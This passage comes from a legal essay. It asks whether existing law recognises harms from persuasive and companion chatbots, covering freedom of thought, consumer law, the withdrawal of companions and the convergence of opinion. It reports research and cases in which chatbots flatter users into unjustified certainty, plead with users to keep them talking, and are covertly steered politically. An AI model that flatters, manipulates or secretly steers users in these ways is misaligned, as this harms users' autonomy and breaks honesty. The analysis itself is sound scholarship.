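Some of the experts Shaheed cites think manipulation can sometimes violate freedom of thought without causing harm, though harm makes it worse. On their view, the tailored chatbot could violate Neil's freedom of thought even though it would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act for lack of significant harm. The plea is a weaker case because freedom of thought may not cover emotions. The American law professor Nita Farahany told Shaheed's inquiry that "thought" should mean something with substantive content, as distinct from emotions and preferences. That definition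 covers Neil's opinion on immigration but not his guilt about logging off. Other experts reply that emotions are part of thinking. If Farahany is right, freedom of thought covers almost the opposite cases from consumer law, which can sometimes deal with the plea but not with a change of belief.

### The case for applying it to chatbots

Alegre has argued since 2017 that this neglected right has gained a practical use because technology companies can infer and influence what people think. In her book *Freedom to Think*, quoted in ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), she writes that the right lets people think ugly thoughts and push them away before acting on them. Neil might try out a harsh opinion about immigrants on the flattering chatbot that he would otherwise have dropped by morning. The chatbot could tell him how perceptive he is before he has decided whether he believes what he said.

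ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, objects to treating thought only as something stored in a person's head, because thinking is an activity and people do much of it with others. O'Callaghan and colleagues similarly cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that thinking begins in conversation between a child and an adult. If that is right, Neil's evening chats are part of how he thinks, not just a record of conclusions he has already reached.

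The German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz has proposed a broader right to mental self-determination. He would presume that an influence is legitimate if it works through conscious, uncoerced processes, as an argument does. The presumption can be rebutted, so a company could not justify secretly exploiting Neil's fear of debt just by pointing out that he read every word.

Official bodies have issued similar warnings and recommendations, but these are not binding. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that personalised algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions and decide independently. In 2026 guidance on generative AI, Council of Europe experts added that chatbots' memory of past conversations raises concerns about "cognitive autonomy" (Council of Europe). In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged governments to prohibit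 digital practices that manipulate children's thoughts. The OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR) wants immediate regulation of chatbots used for companionship or mental health, including bans on some uses.

Rinaldi makes the most specific proposal for Europe. In practice, Article 9 has protected settled religious and philosophical beliefs, and the Strasbourg court has required them to have "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Neil's half-formed doubts in May about immigration would fail that test, though a chatbot may influence him most while he is still unsure. Rinaldi would therefore interpret Article 9 as protecting the process by which people form beliefs and political judgments. Freedom of opinion under Article 10 would protect the stage between private deliberation and speech.

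The word "thought" in Article 9 supports this reading, because it would add little if the article covered only settled convictions. In a case about a Russian party barred from an election, the Strasbourg court also described an intention to vote for a party as a thought. But Rinaldi's proposal requires judges to know what a sound process looks like. Neil may have inherited his old politics from his father without much reflection, and a court could hardly protect that process while condemning ten months of argument with a chatbot. The treaties' drafting records don't supply a standard either. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) studied them in *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* and concluded that, on paper, the right covers manipulation, but that its origins don't settle how to apply it to modern techniques.

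### How courts have treated attempts to change beliefs

Bublitz told Shaheed's inquiry that freedom of thought was "the only human right without any real application". O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Lawyers may see the right as symbolic, partly because nobody can observe a violation inside someone's head, and they may think that rights such as privacy and free expression already provide the same protection.

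*Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999) shows how courts have avoided ruling on the right to freedom of thought. Catalan police took members of an alleged sect to a hotel, where specialists spent ten days trying to "deprogramme" them. This was a direct attempt to change their beliefs, but the Strasbourg court held that Spain had violated their right to liberty and then decided it did not need to consider Article 9, which protects freedom of thought.

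The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, went further in *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). South Korea had kept Yong-Joo Kang in solitary confinement for 13 years. It offered prisoners like him better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced communism. The committee found that this system violated his freedom of thought and opinion, among other rights. So trying to change someone's politics can itself be a violation, at least when a state does it to a prisoner.

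The Strasbourg court's cases on religious conversion are closer to Neil's because they involve people who tried to change others' beliefs by talking to them. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), Greece had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism after he visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor and discussed religion with her. The court held that the conviction violated his freedom of religion. It distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from improper proselytism, such as putting pressure on people in distress, and found that the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means.

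*Larissis v. Greece* (1998) concerned three air force officers whom Greece had convicted of trying to convert both airmen under their command and civilians. The court accepted the convictions concerning the airmen, partly because a subordinate may find it hard to withdraw from a conversation a superior has started. It rejected those concerning the civilians. One civilian was distressed because her marriage had broken down, but the court was not convinced that she needed special protection.

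On this reasoning, Neil's divorce alone would not make a chatbot's arguments improper. He can also close the app more easily than an airman can walk away from an officer. The pleading chatbot, which presses him after he has tried to leave, is more likely to count as improper pressure, but it isn't trying to convert him to anything. These judgments also concerned how far a government may restrict people who try to persuade others, and did not give the person being persuaded a right to sue.

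### Why an absolute right needs a narrow trigger

Courts usually decide human rights cases by asking whether somebody interfered with a right and then whether the interference was justified. They don't ask the second question when the right is absolute, as freedom of thought is. If every hidden attempt to change someone's mind violated freedom of thought, the friends who posted articles to steer a woman away from drinking would be violating it, however good their reasons.

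O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that freedom of thought would always prevail over someone else's freedom of expression if the two conflicted. A strong right to freedom of thought could therefore discourage people from speaking. This could also damage freedom of thought itself, because people need to hear others to think.

Supporters can reply that courts already manage this problem with inhuman and degrading treatment, which the European Convention also bans absolutely. Treatment violates that ban only if it reaches a minimum level of severity, which depends on factors such as how long it lasted and how vulnerable the victim was, so not every rough arrest is a violation. ODIHR summarises academic proposals to treat freedom of thought similarly. Under these proposals, judges would consider how serious the mental effect was, whether the method bypassed the person's control, and whether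 the person was a child, a prisoner or otherwise vulnerable.

This reply works, but it makes the right less useful to Neil. A healthy man of forty-six who read accurate arguments at home would probably fall below any threshold that also protected ordinary persuasion. There are also reasons not to set the threshold low. O'Callaghan and colleagues ask whether some of the alarm about AI and neurotechnology is a moral panic, like the one in 1957 over subliminal advertising. Velez and others found a very small effect of covert persuasion in their eight-week chatbot experiment, which is some reason to take that question seriously.

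A qualified right might suit chatbots better. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights separately protects mental integrity, and governments may limit that right if they have good enough reasons. In his MediaLaws essay, Alessandro Mantelero argues that addictive chatbots can interfere with it by changing how the brain works. He also rejects the defence that users accept the risk voluntarily, because addiction undermines that choice. A court applying this right could weigh Neil's lost sleep against what he gets from the service. But courts have barely begun to define what mental integrity covers.

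### Cognitive liberty

Farahany prefers a wider idea, cognitive liberty, which she defines in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) as the right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes freedom of thought, mental privacy and the freedom to alter one's own mind, such as by using a device to improve concentration. Some groups told Shaheed that cognitive liberty also includes the choice to take mind-altering drugs.

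Freedom of thought mainly protects Neil from other people, while cognitive liberty would also protect his choice to let a chatbot influence him. He could use cognitive liberty to object to the tailored chatbot's secret targeting, and also to a law that stopped him from asking a chatbot to challenge his politics, even if officials thought the habit was bad for him.

Cognitive liberty is useful for testing proposed restrictions because it takes the user's own wishes into account. But no major human rights treaty names it, so judges would have to derive it from existing rights. It also doesn't resolve the familiar problem that Neil's wish to keep talking may itself be a product of the conversations.

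### Freedom of thought in American law

The United States has ratified the Covenant, but declared that people cannot bring claims in American courts under Article 18 or the treaty's other main rights without further legislation. The First Amendment does not mention thought, but the Supreme Court has protected it in several cases.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's home for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Georgia had argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. Justice Marshall replied that Georgia seemed to be claiming a right "to control the moral content of a person's thoughts".

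*Stanley* concerned control of people's minds, but it would probably help the company more than Neil. Georgia was trying to protect someone's mind from what he chose to view at home, and a legislature that restricted chatbots because they gave users bad opinions would be making much the same argument. *Stanley* is less of an obstacle to rules for sellers, since two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, the Court held that a right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to distribute it. But *Reidel* concerned obscenity, which has no First Amendment protection outside the home, whereas political argument does.

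In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make a Jehovah's Witness display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. He had covered the motto because it conflicted with his beliefs, and spent 15 days in jail after refusing to pay a fine. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the First Amendment protects freedom of thought "against state action", and that this freedom includes a right not to speak.

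Those words exclude a claim against a private chatbot company. The company could even cite *Wooley* and *Moody* to challenge a law requiring its chatbot to present both sides. *Wooley* would help Neil if a government made him repeat its views, but nobody made him repeat the chatbot's views.

### Reaching private companies

Like Article 10, Articles 9 and 18 would not let Neil sue the company directly. Shaheed asks technology companies to assess whether their products might violate freedom of thought, choose safer alternatives and publish regular reports. He bases this on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that these have no enforcement mechanism.

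A state's duty to protect people from one another can also arise under Article 9. In *Eweida v. United Kingdom* (2013), British Airways had sent a check-in worker home without pay for wearing a visible cross. The Strasbourg court held that the United Kingdom had failed to protect her freedom of religion, because its courts had given too much weight to the airline's corporate image. Neil could similarly argue that his government had failed to protect him from the tailored chatbot. But the judges in *Eweida* knew what the airline had forbidden and how much pay the worker had lost, whereas Neil would have to show what the chatbot did to his thinking.

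O'Callaghan and colleagues see a more practical use for the right in interpreting European legislation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, which could include freedom of thought. This duty would not cover a private chatbot that is neither a platform nor a search engine. Courts could also use the right to decide what "manipulative" means in the AI Act, for example by asking whether a person was able to reason about the influence. This might settle whether the tailored chatbot's technique is manipulative, but the Act would still separately require significant harm.

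### When protecting thought threatens it

A government with a duty to protect thought may decide what healthy thinking looks like. Shaheed records warnings that states could use a duty to create good conditions for thought as an excuse for propaganda, re-education and control of the media. He also describes reports from China's Xinjiang region, where the authorities have detained Uighurs in camps and presented this as cleansing them of extremist ideas. The police in *Riera Blume* were also supposedly freeing people from a sect's influence.

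Enforcing the right could also force people to reveal the thoughts it is meant to protect. To find out whether a chatbot had manipulated Neil, an inspector might want to read ten months of his conversations, including what he said about his divorce and his doubts about his party.

Freedom of thought also limits the regulator. Rinaldi wants judges to use Articles 9 and 10 to assess governments' responses to political manipulation as well as the manipulation itself. An inspector could test a chatbot with invented users and examine the company's instructions and training records without reading Neil's chats. A general power to correct unhealthy political influence would be much harder to reconcile with an absolute right, because to use it, officials would have to judge what people had come to believe.

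## Which injuries does no existing doctrine recognise?

A claim over Neil's change of politics would probably fail under every body of law from tort to freedom of thought. Many other complaints about persuasive AI would fail too, but not always because the law doesn't recognise the injury. Some claimants have an injury that courts accept but can't prove what caused it. Others can prove the cause but lose because the law protects the speech that hurt them. The injury is missing from the law only when neither problem explains why the claim fails.

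### Three kinds of gap

Suppose Neil becomes clinically depressed after a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot. Courts already recognise this kind of injury, since a Los Angeles jury compensated K.G.M. for harm to her mental health in March 2026. But Neil's case has a proof gap, because he has also divorced, lost touch with two friends and slept badly, and he may be unable to show that the chatbot caused his depression.

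The father in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) faced a speech gap, because he proved a recognised injury but lost his remedy under free speech law. Members of a Kansas church had picketed near the funeral of his son, Matthew Snyder, an American marine who had died in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury found that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on the father and awarded him millions of dollars. The Supreme Court set the award aside by eight votes to one, mainly because the signs addressed matters of public concern.

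A recognition gap exists when no doctrine treats what happened as an injury. The test for one begins by asking whether Neil would win if the court had a perfect record of what he would have thought and done without the chatbot. If he would, his problem was proof. If he would still lose, even if the law also gave the chatbot's words no special protection, he has a recognition gap. His change of politics is an example, because no court treats a vote for a different party as damage, however good the evidence of its cause.

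A claim has to establish who is bound, what act the rule forbids, what injury counts, what caused it and who may seek a remedy. It can have gaps in several of these elements, so closing one may only expose another. Six cases show where the gaps are. In each, the user is a healthy adult who has lost no money.

### True arguments and hidden aims

Salvi and others ran an experiment with a chatbot similar to the one that uses Neil's fear of debt to argue truthfully for a tax cut. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to each person, outperformed human persuaders in 64.4% of cases among people without strong prior opinions. It is unclear how much the tailoring contributed, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little in their much larger experiments.

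Neil could name the company and describe what it did, but he could not show an injury that a court would recognise. European data protection law would help him only if the company had misused his data. An American legislature could declare this kind of persuasion an injury, but the law would then run into free speech protections, as Vermont's limits on the use of data in marketing did in *Sorrell*.

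Developers have also steered chatbots politically without telling users. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) cites Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and President Trump, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model adjusts its answers to fit Communist Party policy. Radsch argues that American law imposes no duty of loyalty on chatbots and no basic ban on interfering with people's minds. Her argument is broadly right but leaves out the law on deception.

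The FTC's proposed policy would cover a company that advertises impartial answers and secretly steers them. If the company makes no such claim, the agency would have to argue that silence alone misled people. European consumer law forbids traders to leave out information that customers need when choosing a product, so a regulator there might find that case a little easier to make. Neither the American nor the European case would be about what happened to the users' opinions.

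### Flattery and lost time

Flattery can strengthen a belief without any false statement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence with help from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence in the guess and received another sequence.

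Many people doing this kind of puzzle guess a narrower rule, such as "add two each time". An agreeable chatbot might then offer 8, 10 and 12. This sequence follows the true rule, so the chatbot has said nothing false, but it also fits the mistaken guess and so can't expose the mistake. Only 5.9% of participants who used an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident, by about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

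Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Someone who believes the examples are a fair sample should grow more confident with each one that fits their guess. If the chatbot has chosen the examples to match the guess, the person's confidence rises without bringing them closer to the truth. This weakens the reply that a sensible adult would see through flattery, because the user's only error is to misjudge how the chatbot picks its examples.

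Flattery can affect people's relationships as well as their guesses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared flattering and more critical replies about personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. The flattering replies left people more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. If Neil's chatbot assured him that his sister owed him an apology and he stopped calling her, he might regret it for years.

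Neil would still have no claim. A doctor who agreed with every patient's self-diagnosis would be negligent because doctors have a professional duty to give careful advice, and the patient usually suffers a physical injury. Neil's chatbot never took him on as a patient, and his injury is unjustified certainty. If that certainty became a delusion that needed treatment, tort law would recognise the illness, and his main difficulty would be proof. Researchers could measure mistaken certainty in the number game because they had chosen the rule and knew the correct answer. A judge has no such answer for immigration policy, and only a partial one for a quarrel between siblings.

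American and European law differ most on lost time without illness. Neil's 200 lost hours are not an injury in American tort law, and the FTC would struggle to treat them as one. If the EU adopts the Digital Fairness Act, European law would mostly recognise this harm, but a regulator would still have to prove that the app's tactics were likely to keep people there. The goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues documented how an app can prolong a conversation, though only by a minute or so.

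### When a companion changes or disappears

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users wrote about the change as a bereavement. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example at work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts are evidence that such grief occurs, but they can't establish how common it is, because they came from only 381 accounts and people who post under a protest hashtag are probably more upset than most users.

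*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or ended a service that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, it compares posts in the relevant Reddit forums before and after the change. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several signs of distress rose further when the company had removed features that sustained the relationship. Software classified the posts, and its classifications are not diagnoses, but the pattern across so many events is hard to dismiss as a few people's overreaction.

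Suppose a company retires an AI companion that Neil has used for eight months. He can identify the company, the act and the date, and his messages from that week describe his grief. Causation is unusually easy to prove here, so it is especially clear that the obstacle is the law's failure to recognise his injury. Ordinary grief is not an illness, and companies have no general duty in tort law to keep a service running because someone loves it.

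The law's treatment of pets suggests that Neil is far from having a claim. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only the loss of a pet would grieve them more. Yet in American courts, an owner whose dog dies through someone else's carelessness can usually recover only financial losses, because the law treats the dog as property. Neil doesn't even own his companion, and his contract probably lets the company change it.

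European law gives Neil slightly more protection. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital services, a company must give users reasonable notice of any change that has more than a minor negative effect on them. Users can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version. Data protection law also lets Neil ask for a copy of his chats, as do the laws of California and some other states. But the right to end the contract is of little use to someone who is upset about losing the chatbot.

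A copy of the chats may not help much either. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined online discussions in China after several large companies retired characters that users had created. Many people moved their conversation records to another service and found that the new companion lacked the old one's memories and behaved differently. China's rules on human-like AI, in force since July 15, 2026, require companies to give notice before ending a service, but Yuan and colleagues point out that the rules set no minimum notice period. The rules also forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence.

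Those two aims can conflict. Do and colleagues found that companies had made 15 of the 30 changes for safety or regulatory reasons, as when Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats. A right to keep a companion would obstruct the kind of protection bereaved families have demanded. It would be unreasonable, too, to require a bankrupt company to keep its servers running. The stronger complaint is about how companies end relationships they have encouraged. They failed to give adequate notice in 20 of the 30 cases, and in 22 they offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

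### Opinions that grow more alike

The last case concerns a whole population, whose opinions may converge if most people test them on a few similar chatbots. The evidence is weaker than for the other cases. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models, or talk about travel instead. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The models came from six different companies but shifted opinions in very similar ways, so switching to a rival chatbot may not expose a user to a different influence.

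People's opinions can all move in the same direction without becoming more alike. If a chatbot moves three people at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale up by one point each, they end at 3, 6 and 9 and disagree as much as before. Their opinions converge only if the people at the ends move towards the middle, say to 4, 5 and 6. Hewitt and colleagues found no sign of convergence. The spread of opinions grew slightly, but not significantly more than among the people who had talked about travel.

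A slower process could still produce convergence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn beliefs from people's writing, repeat them in their answers and later train on text that those answers have influenced. It reports some real-world evidence of the loop, but also cases in which diversity increased. The clearest evidence of growing similarity concerns fiction. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with 293 writers in which AI help made stories more fluent and more similar. Convergence of political opinion is therefore a plausible harm, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

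The table gives the likely result for each case, for a healthy adult who has lost no money.

| Case | Tort | Consumer law | Privacy law | AI laws | Free speech and thought | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True arguments tailored to a weak point | No injury | No, unless the company promised impartiality | EU: possible misuse of data. US: little | EU: no significant harm. US: none | US: protects the company. Europe: untested | Recognition, then speech in the US |
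| Hidden political steering | No injury | Yes, if it contradicts the company's claims | Only if it uses personal data | EU: no significant harm. US: none | US: partly protects the company. Europe: untested | Recognition, except for the deception |
| Flattery that hardens a belief | No injury without illness | Weak, unless the company promised candid advice | Little | EU: no significant harm. Washington State: minors only | US: may protect the company. Europe: weak | Recognition |
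| Lost time without illness | No injury | EU: possible. US: weak | EU: possible if data timed the pleas | EU: harm probably too small. Washington State: minors only | US: depends on the rule. Europe: weak | US: recognition. EU: increasingly proof |
| Companion altered or withdrawn | No injury without illness | EU: notice and a free exit. US: mostly the contract | A copy of the chats in the EU and some US states | None | No clear claim | Recognition |
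| Opinions growing more alike | No claimant | No | No | EU: some duties to assess risks to society. US: none | US: may protect the company. Europe: no individual victim | Recognition and proof |

### Why nobody can sue over convergence

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 400 hold one view of immigration, 350 a second and 250 a third. Ten years later, 800 hold the first view. The original 400 have not changed their minds. Another 400 have adopted the first view and think they are now right. The remaining 200 have fewer allies, but the law never entitled them to any. Everyone may be worse off, because if the majority is mistaken, it now meets fewer people who could correct it. But nobody has suffered a loss that their neighbours do not share.

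In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) calls this kind of injury societal harm and distinguishes it from collective harm, which is the sum of what happens to individuals, as when a million users each lose an hour. Societal harm damages an interest that people hold in common, such as fair elections, and affects people who never used the system. A class action can combine claims for the lost hours, but it doesn't work for societal harm when there are no individual losses to combine.

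Smuha also explains why individuals seldom challenge AI systems even when they have a small claim. They may not notice the harm, or may find it too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may also consent because the service benefits them, even though some of the harm falls on others. Neil could agree to every use of his data in return for a free chatbot, but he can't consent on behalf of a neighbour who is also affected by the election result.

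In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's trade agency, Lund argues that EU rules mostly miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI because they address illegal conduct or clear harm to an individual. The main exception is the AI Act's duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. A regulator enforces that duty, so no claimant has to show a personal loss. But the regulator would still need evidence that opinions were converging and a reason to consider that harmful.

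Environmental law has long dealt with harm of this kind. One factory's smoke may injure nobody in particular, and the damage may take decades to appear. Smuha describes how European law requires developers to assess a project's effects before work starts and gives the public a say. An EU agency collects environmental data, and the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, lets anyone ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason. Environmental groups can often go to court without showing that they were injured themselves. American law is stricter. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court turned away a conservation group's challenge to a ski resort because the group had not claimed that any of its members used the valley where the resort would be built.

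The comparison with pollution has a serious weakness. Scientists can measure the lead in a river and broadly agree that less is better, but nobody knows how much disagreement a town should have. Less disagreement is sometimes an improvement, as when people came to agree that smoking causes cancer. Smuha acknowledges that abstract interests are harder to measure than oil spills, but suggests breaking them down into more concrete parts. That might work for the fairness of an election, but it is less promising for diversity of opinion, because people would first have to agree on which opinions were worth keeping.

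Election law avoids this difficulty by protecting a procedure. On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on its own initiative, so no voter had to come forward as a victim. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) reports that the court relied on declassified intelligence documents. The court found that one candidate had benefited from the misuse of social media algorithms and from campaign material without the required labels, and had declared no campaign spending. According to *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*, a later decision of the European Court of Human Rights, the Romanian court held that voters' right to form an opinion includes protection from unjustified influence.

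The Romanian ruling comes closer than anything else in European law to treating belief shaping as an injury in itself. But the court objected to influence through "unlawful and disproportionate acts", and it could point to broken rules on labels and money. A chatbot that persuaded people with accurate arguments might not have broken any such rules. The ruling is also controversial. The same court had declined to annul the vote four days earlier, and Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the annulment "extreme and deeply concerning".

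The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, would allow an election to be invalidated over outside influence only if that influence affected the vote so much that the result no longer reflects the voters' will, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). If chatbots shifted the margin by a tenth of a percentage point, the shift could meet that standard only in a near tie. American courts can order a new election over illegal ballots, but ordering one because lawful arguments had persuaded voters would conflict with the First Amendment. Election law also can't remedy a gradual narrowing of opinion, because there is no particular vote for officials to hold again.

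### How injuries have gained legal names

The law can come to recognise new injuries. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that American law should protect privacy. Newspapers had begun to print gossip about people and photographs of them without their consent. Defamation law offered little help when the gossip was true, much as laws against false statements offer little help against the tailored chatbot.

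Warren and Brandeis presented their proposal as the next step in an old process. *The Right to Privacy* describes the common law as growing "in its eternal youth" to meet society's new demands. Courts first gave remedies for physical attacks, and later for the fear of an attack, even if no blow landed. Warren and Brandeis said this change recognised "the legal value of sensations", and argued that the right to life had come to include a right "to be let alone".

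The article did not change the law by itself. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognise a right to privacy when a flour company printed a girl's portrait on its advertisements, and the state legislature passed a statute in response the next year. Georgia's Supreme Court accepted the right in 1905. Recognising the right still left some speech beyond its reach, because American courts have since made it hard to punish the press for publishing true facts of public concern.

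Sexual harassment got its name more recently. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly made unwanted advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she struggled to explain why she had left, and the state refused to pay. In 1975 a group of women planning a public meeting about such experiences chose the term "sexual harassment".

Some early court decisions treated a supervisor's advances as a private matter that had little to do with employment. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that harassment could be unlawful discrimination even if the worker lost no money. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), it added that the worker need not prove serious psychological injury. Most claims over attention and attachment now fail because they can't show financial loss or serious psychological injury, the two requirements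 these decisions removed for harassment.

### Why a name matters

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood's experience to explain hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of something important that happened to them, or explain it to others, because their society lacks a concept for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* places it among the wrongs people suffer as knowers. The professor's conduct harmed Wood, and she suffered again because she could not describe it in terms the official would accept.

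Once a harm has a name, people can compare experiences that each had thought private, and courts can define it. An article in BroadAgenda, published by the University of Canberra, applies Fricker's idea to coercive control, a pattern of domination within a relationship. One partner may check the other's phone, criticise their friends and control their spending, though each act alone may seem minor. England and Wales made the pattern a crime in 2015. The cumulative effect of persuasive AI is similarly hard to describe because no single evening of Neil's year contains much to complain about.

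Some companion users seem to lack a word for what happened to them. Lai notes that after the loss of GPT-4o, a student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The student had to use the language of death for something that was neither a death nor an ordinary software update. Companies, meanwhile, have well-developed terms of their own. If a plea to stay keeps Neil up for another half-hour, the company can record the extra time as "engagement", which makes his loss sound like a success.

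But Neil's case does not fit Fricker's account neatly. For Fricker, a missing concept is an injustice only if it is missing because a group was excluded from shaping society's shared meanings. Women in the 1970s met this condition because they had little influence over the law and the workplace. Neil is a middle-aged manager, and he lacks a concept for his experience because chatbots are new. On Fricker's view, he may just be unlucky to have had the experience before anyone had named it. Other philosophers reject her condition, so they could still say that he suffers an injustice.

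Wood also knew that something was wrong before she had a word for it, and so does a user who mourns a companion or resents having stayed up until two. Neil doesn't feel that anything is wrong with his new politics. A name for belief shaping might help him notice an influence he had missed, but it might equally teach him to regard a sound argument as an injury. The history of sexual harassment therefore gives more support for naming lost time and the abrupt withdrawal of a companion than for naming a change of mind.

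### The ordinary costs of living among other minds

Courts and legislatures may be right to offer no remedy in most of these cases. People have always changed one another's minds with selective arguments, flattered their friends and kept them talking too late. They grieve when a favourite café closes or a neighbour moves away. If all of this were compensated, courts would have to supervise much of ordinary life, and people would have reason to be wary of saying anything persuasive.

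The law has also abandoned some injuries it once recognised. American courts used to let a husband, and later a wife, sue a third person for "alienation of affections", or turning a spouse's love away from the marriage. The claim treated a change in someone's feelings as an injury for which an outsider should pay. It encouraged blackmail, and it treated the spouse who had fallen out of love as stolen property. Indiana abolished it in 1935 and most other states have followed, although a few, including North Carolina, still allow it. A claim for changing someone's political opinions would have much the same faults.

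Some influence is also good for people. Hewitt and colleagues compared the opinion shifts in their experiment with those from four earlier projects in which citizens heard from competing experts and discussed policy in small groups. People who talked to chatbots tended to move in the same direction as people who had deliberated. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the chatbots worked by the same means. Still, it would be odd to call a change of mind an injury when careful discussion might have produced it too.

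The sceptical view is strongest on true arguments and converging opinions, where recognising an injury would require officials to decide what people ought to believe. It is also persuasive on mild flattery. It is weaker on hidden steering, because people can allow for a friend's known politics but not for an instruction they have never seen. It is weaker still on lost time and on companions that vanish without warning, where a court could examine what the company did without judging anybody's opinions. Friends are also a poor comparison because a friend who begs Neil to stay for another hour loses an hour of sleep too, and can't first test a hundred versions of the plea on other people.

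## Can the law recognise these injuries without becoming censorship?

To protect people like Neil from losing sleep to a chatbot, a legislature would have to define what it forbids clearly enough for companies to comply. California tried something similar for children with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which its legislature passed unanimously in 2022. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit kept the Act's main rules on children's data and dark patterns on hold because their wording was probably too vague. The case, NetChoice v. Bonta, has the same name as the earlier one about addictive feeds but concerns a different law.

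### Why "well-being" was too vague

The Act covers businesses with online services that children under 18 are likely to use. One rule forbade them to use a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". Another forbade dark patterns that led children to do anything materially detrimental to their health or well-being. Other rules restricted profiling and the collection and reuse of data, with exceptions for practices in "the best interests of children".

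A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this test more strictly when speech is involved. California argued that the Act's wording plainly meant meaningful harm to a child's health or happiness, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, replied that these were extreme examples, and that businesses could not tell from the Act whether harder cases such as "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" counted.

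The words "a child" made the problem worse. Suppose a homework app sends a reminder every evening to a million children, and one of them lies awake worrying about it. On Smith's reading, the company could be liable for that one child if a regulator considered the harm material. The penalty was up to $2,500 per affected child even for negligence, so the company could owe up to $25 million if 10,000 children were affected.

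California borrowed the phrase "best interests" from family law, where it works because a judge hears evidence about a particular child. The Act instead required companies to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use a service. The requirement that a company have "reason to know" of the harm didn't help, because it was unclear what counted as harm. The Act defined dark patterns as interfaces that substantially subvert or impair users' autonomy, decision-making or choice, but this definition didn't specify which of the resulting harms were material.

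Critics and supporters of the Act read the ruling differently. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* calls the privacy language a smokescreen for controlling what children could read. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* stresses that the court objected only to certain terms. EPIC's reading is closer to what the court decided, because the trial judge had rejected NetChoice's separate free speech challenge to these rules and Smith did not revisit it. But Techdirt's worry is reasonable, because an official could use a rule about well-being against an accurate article that upset a teenager. *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) notes that other states' design codes use the same terms, so companies may now challenge those too.

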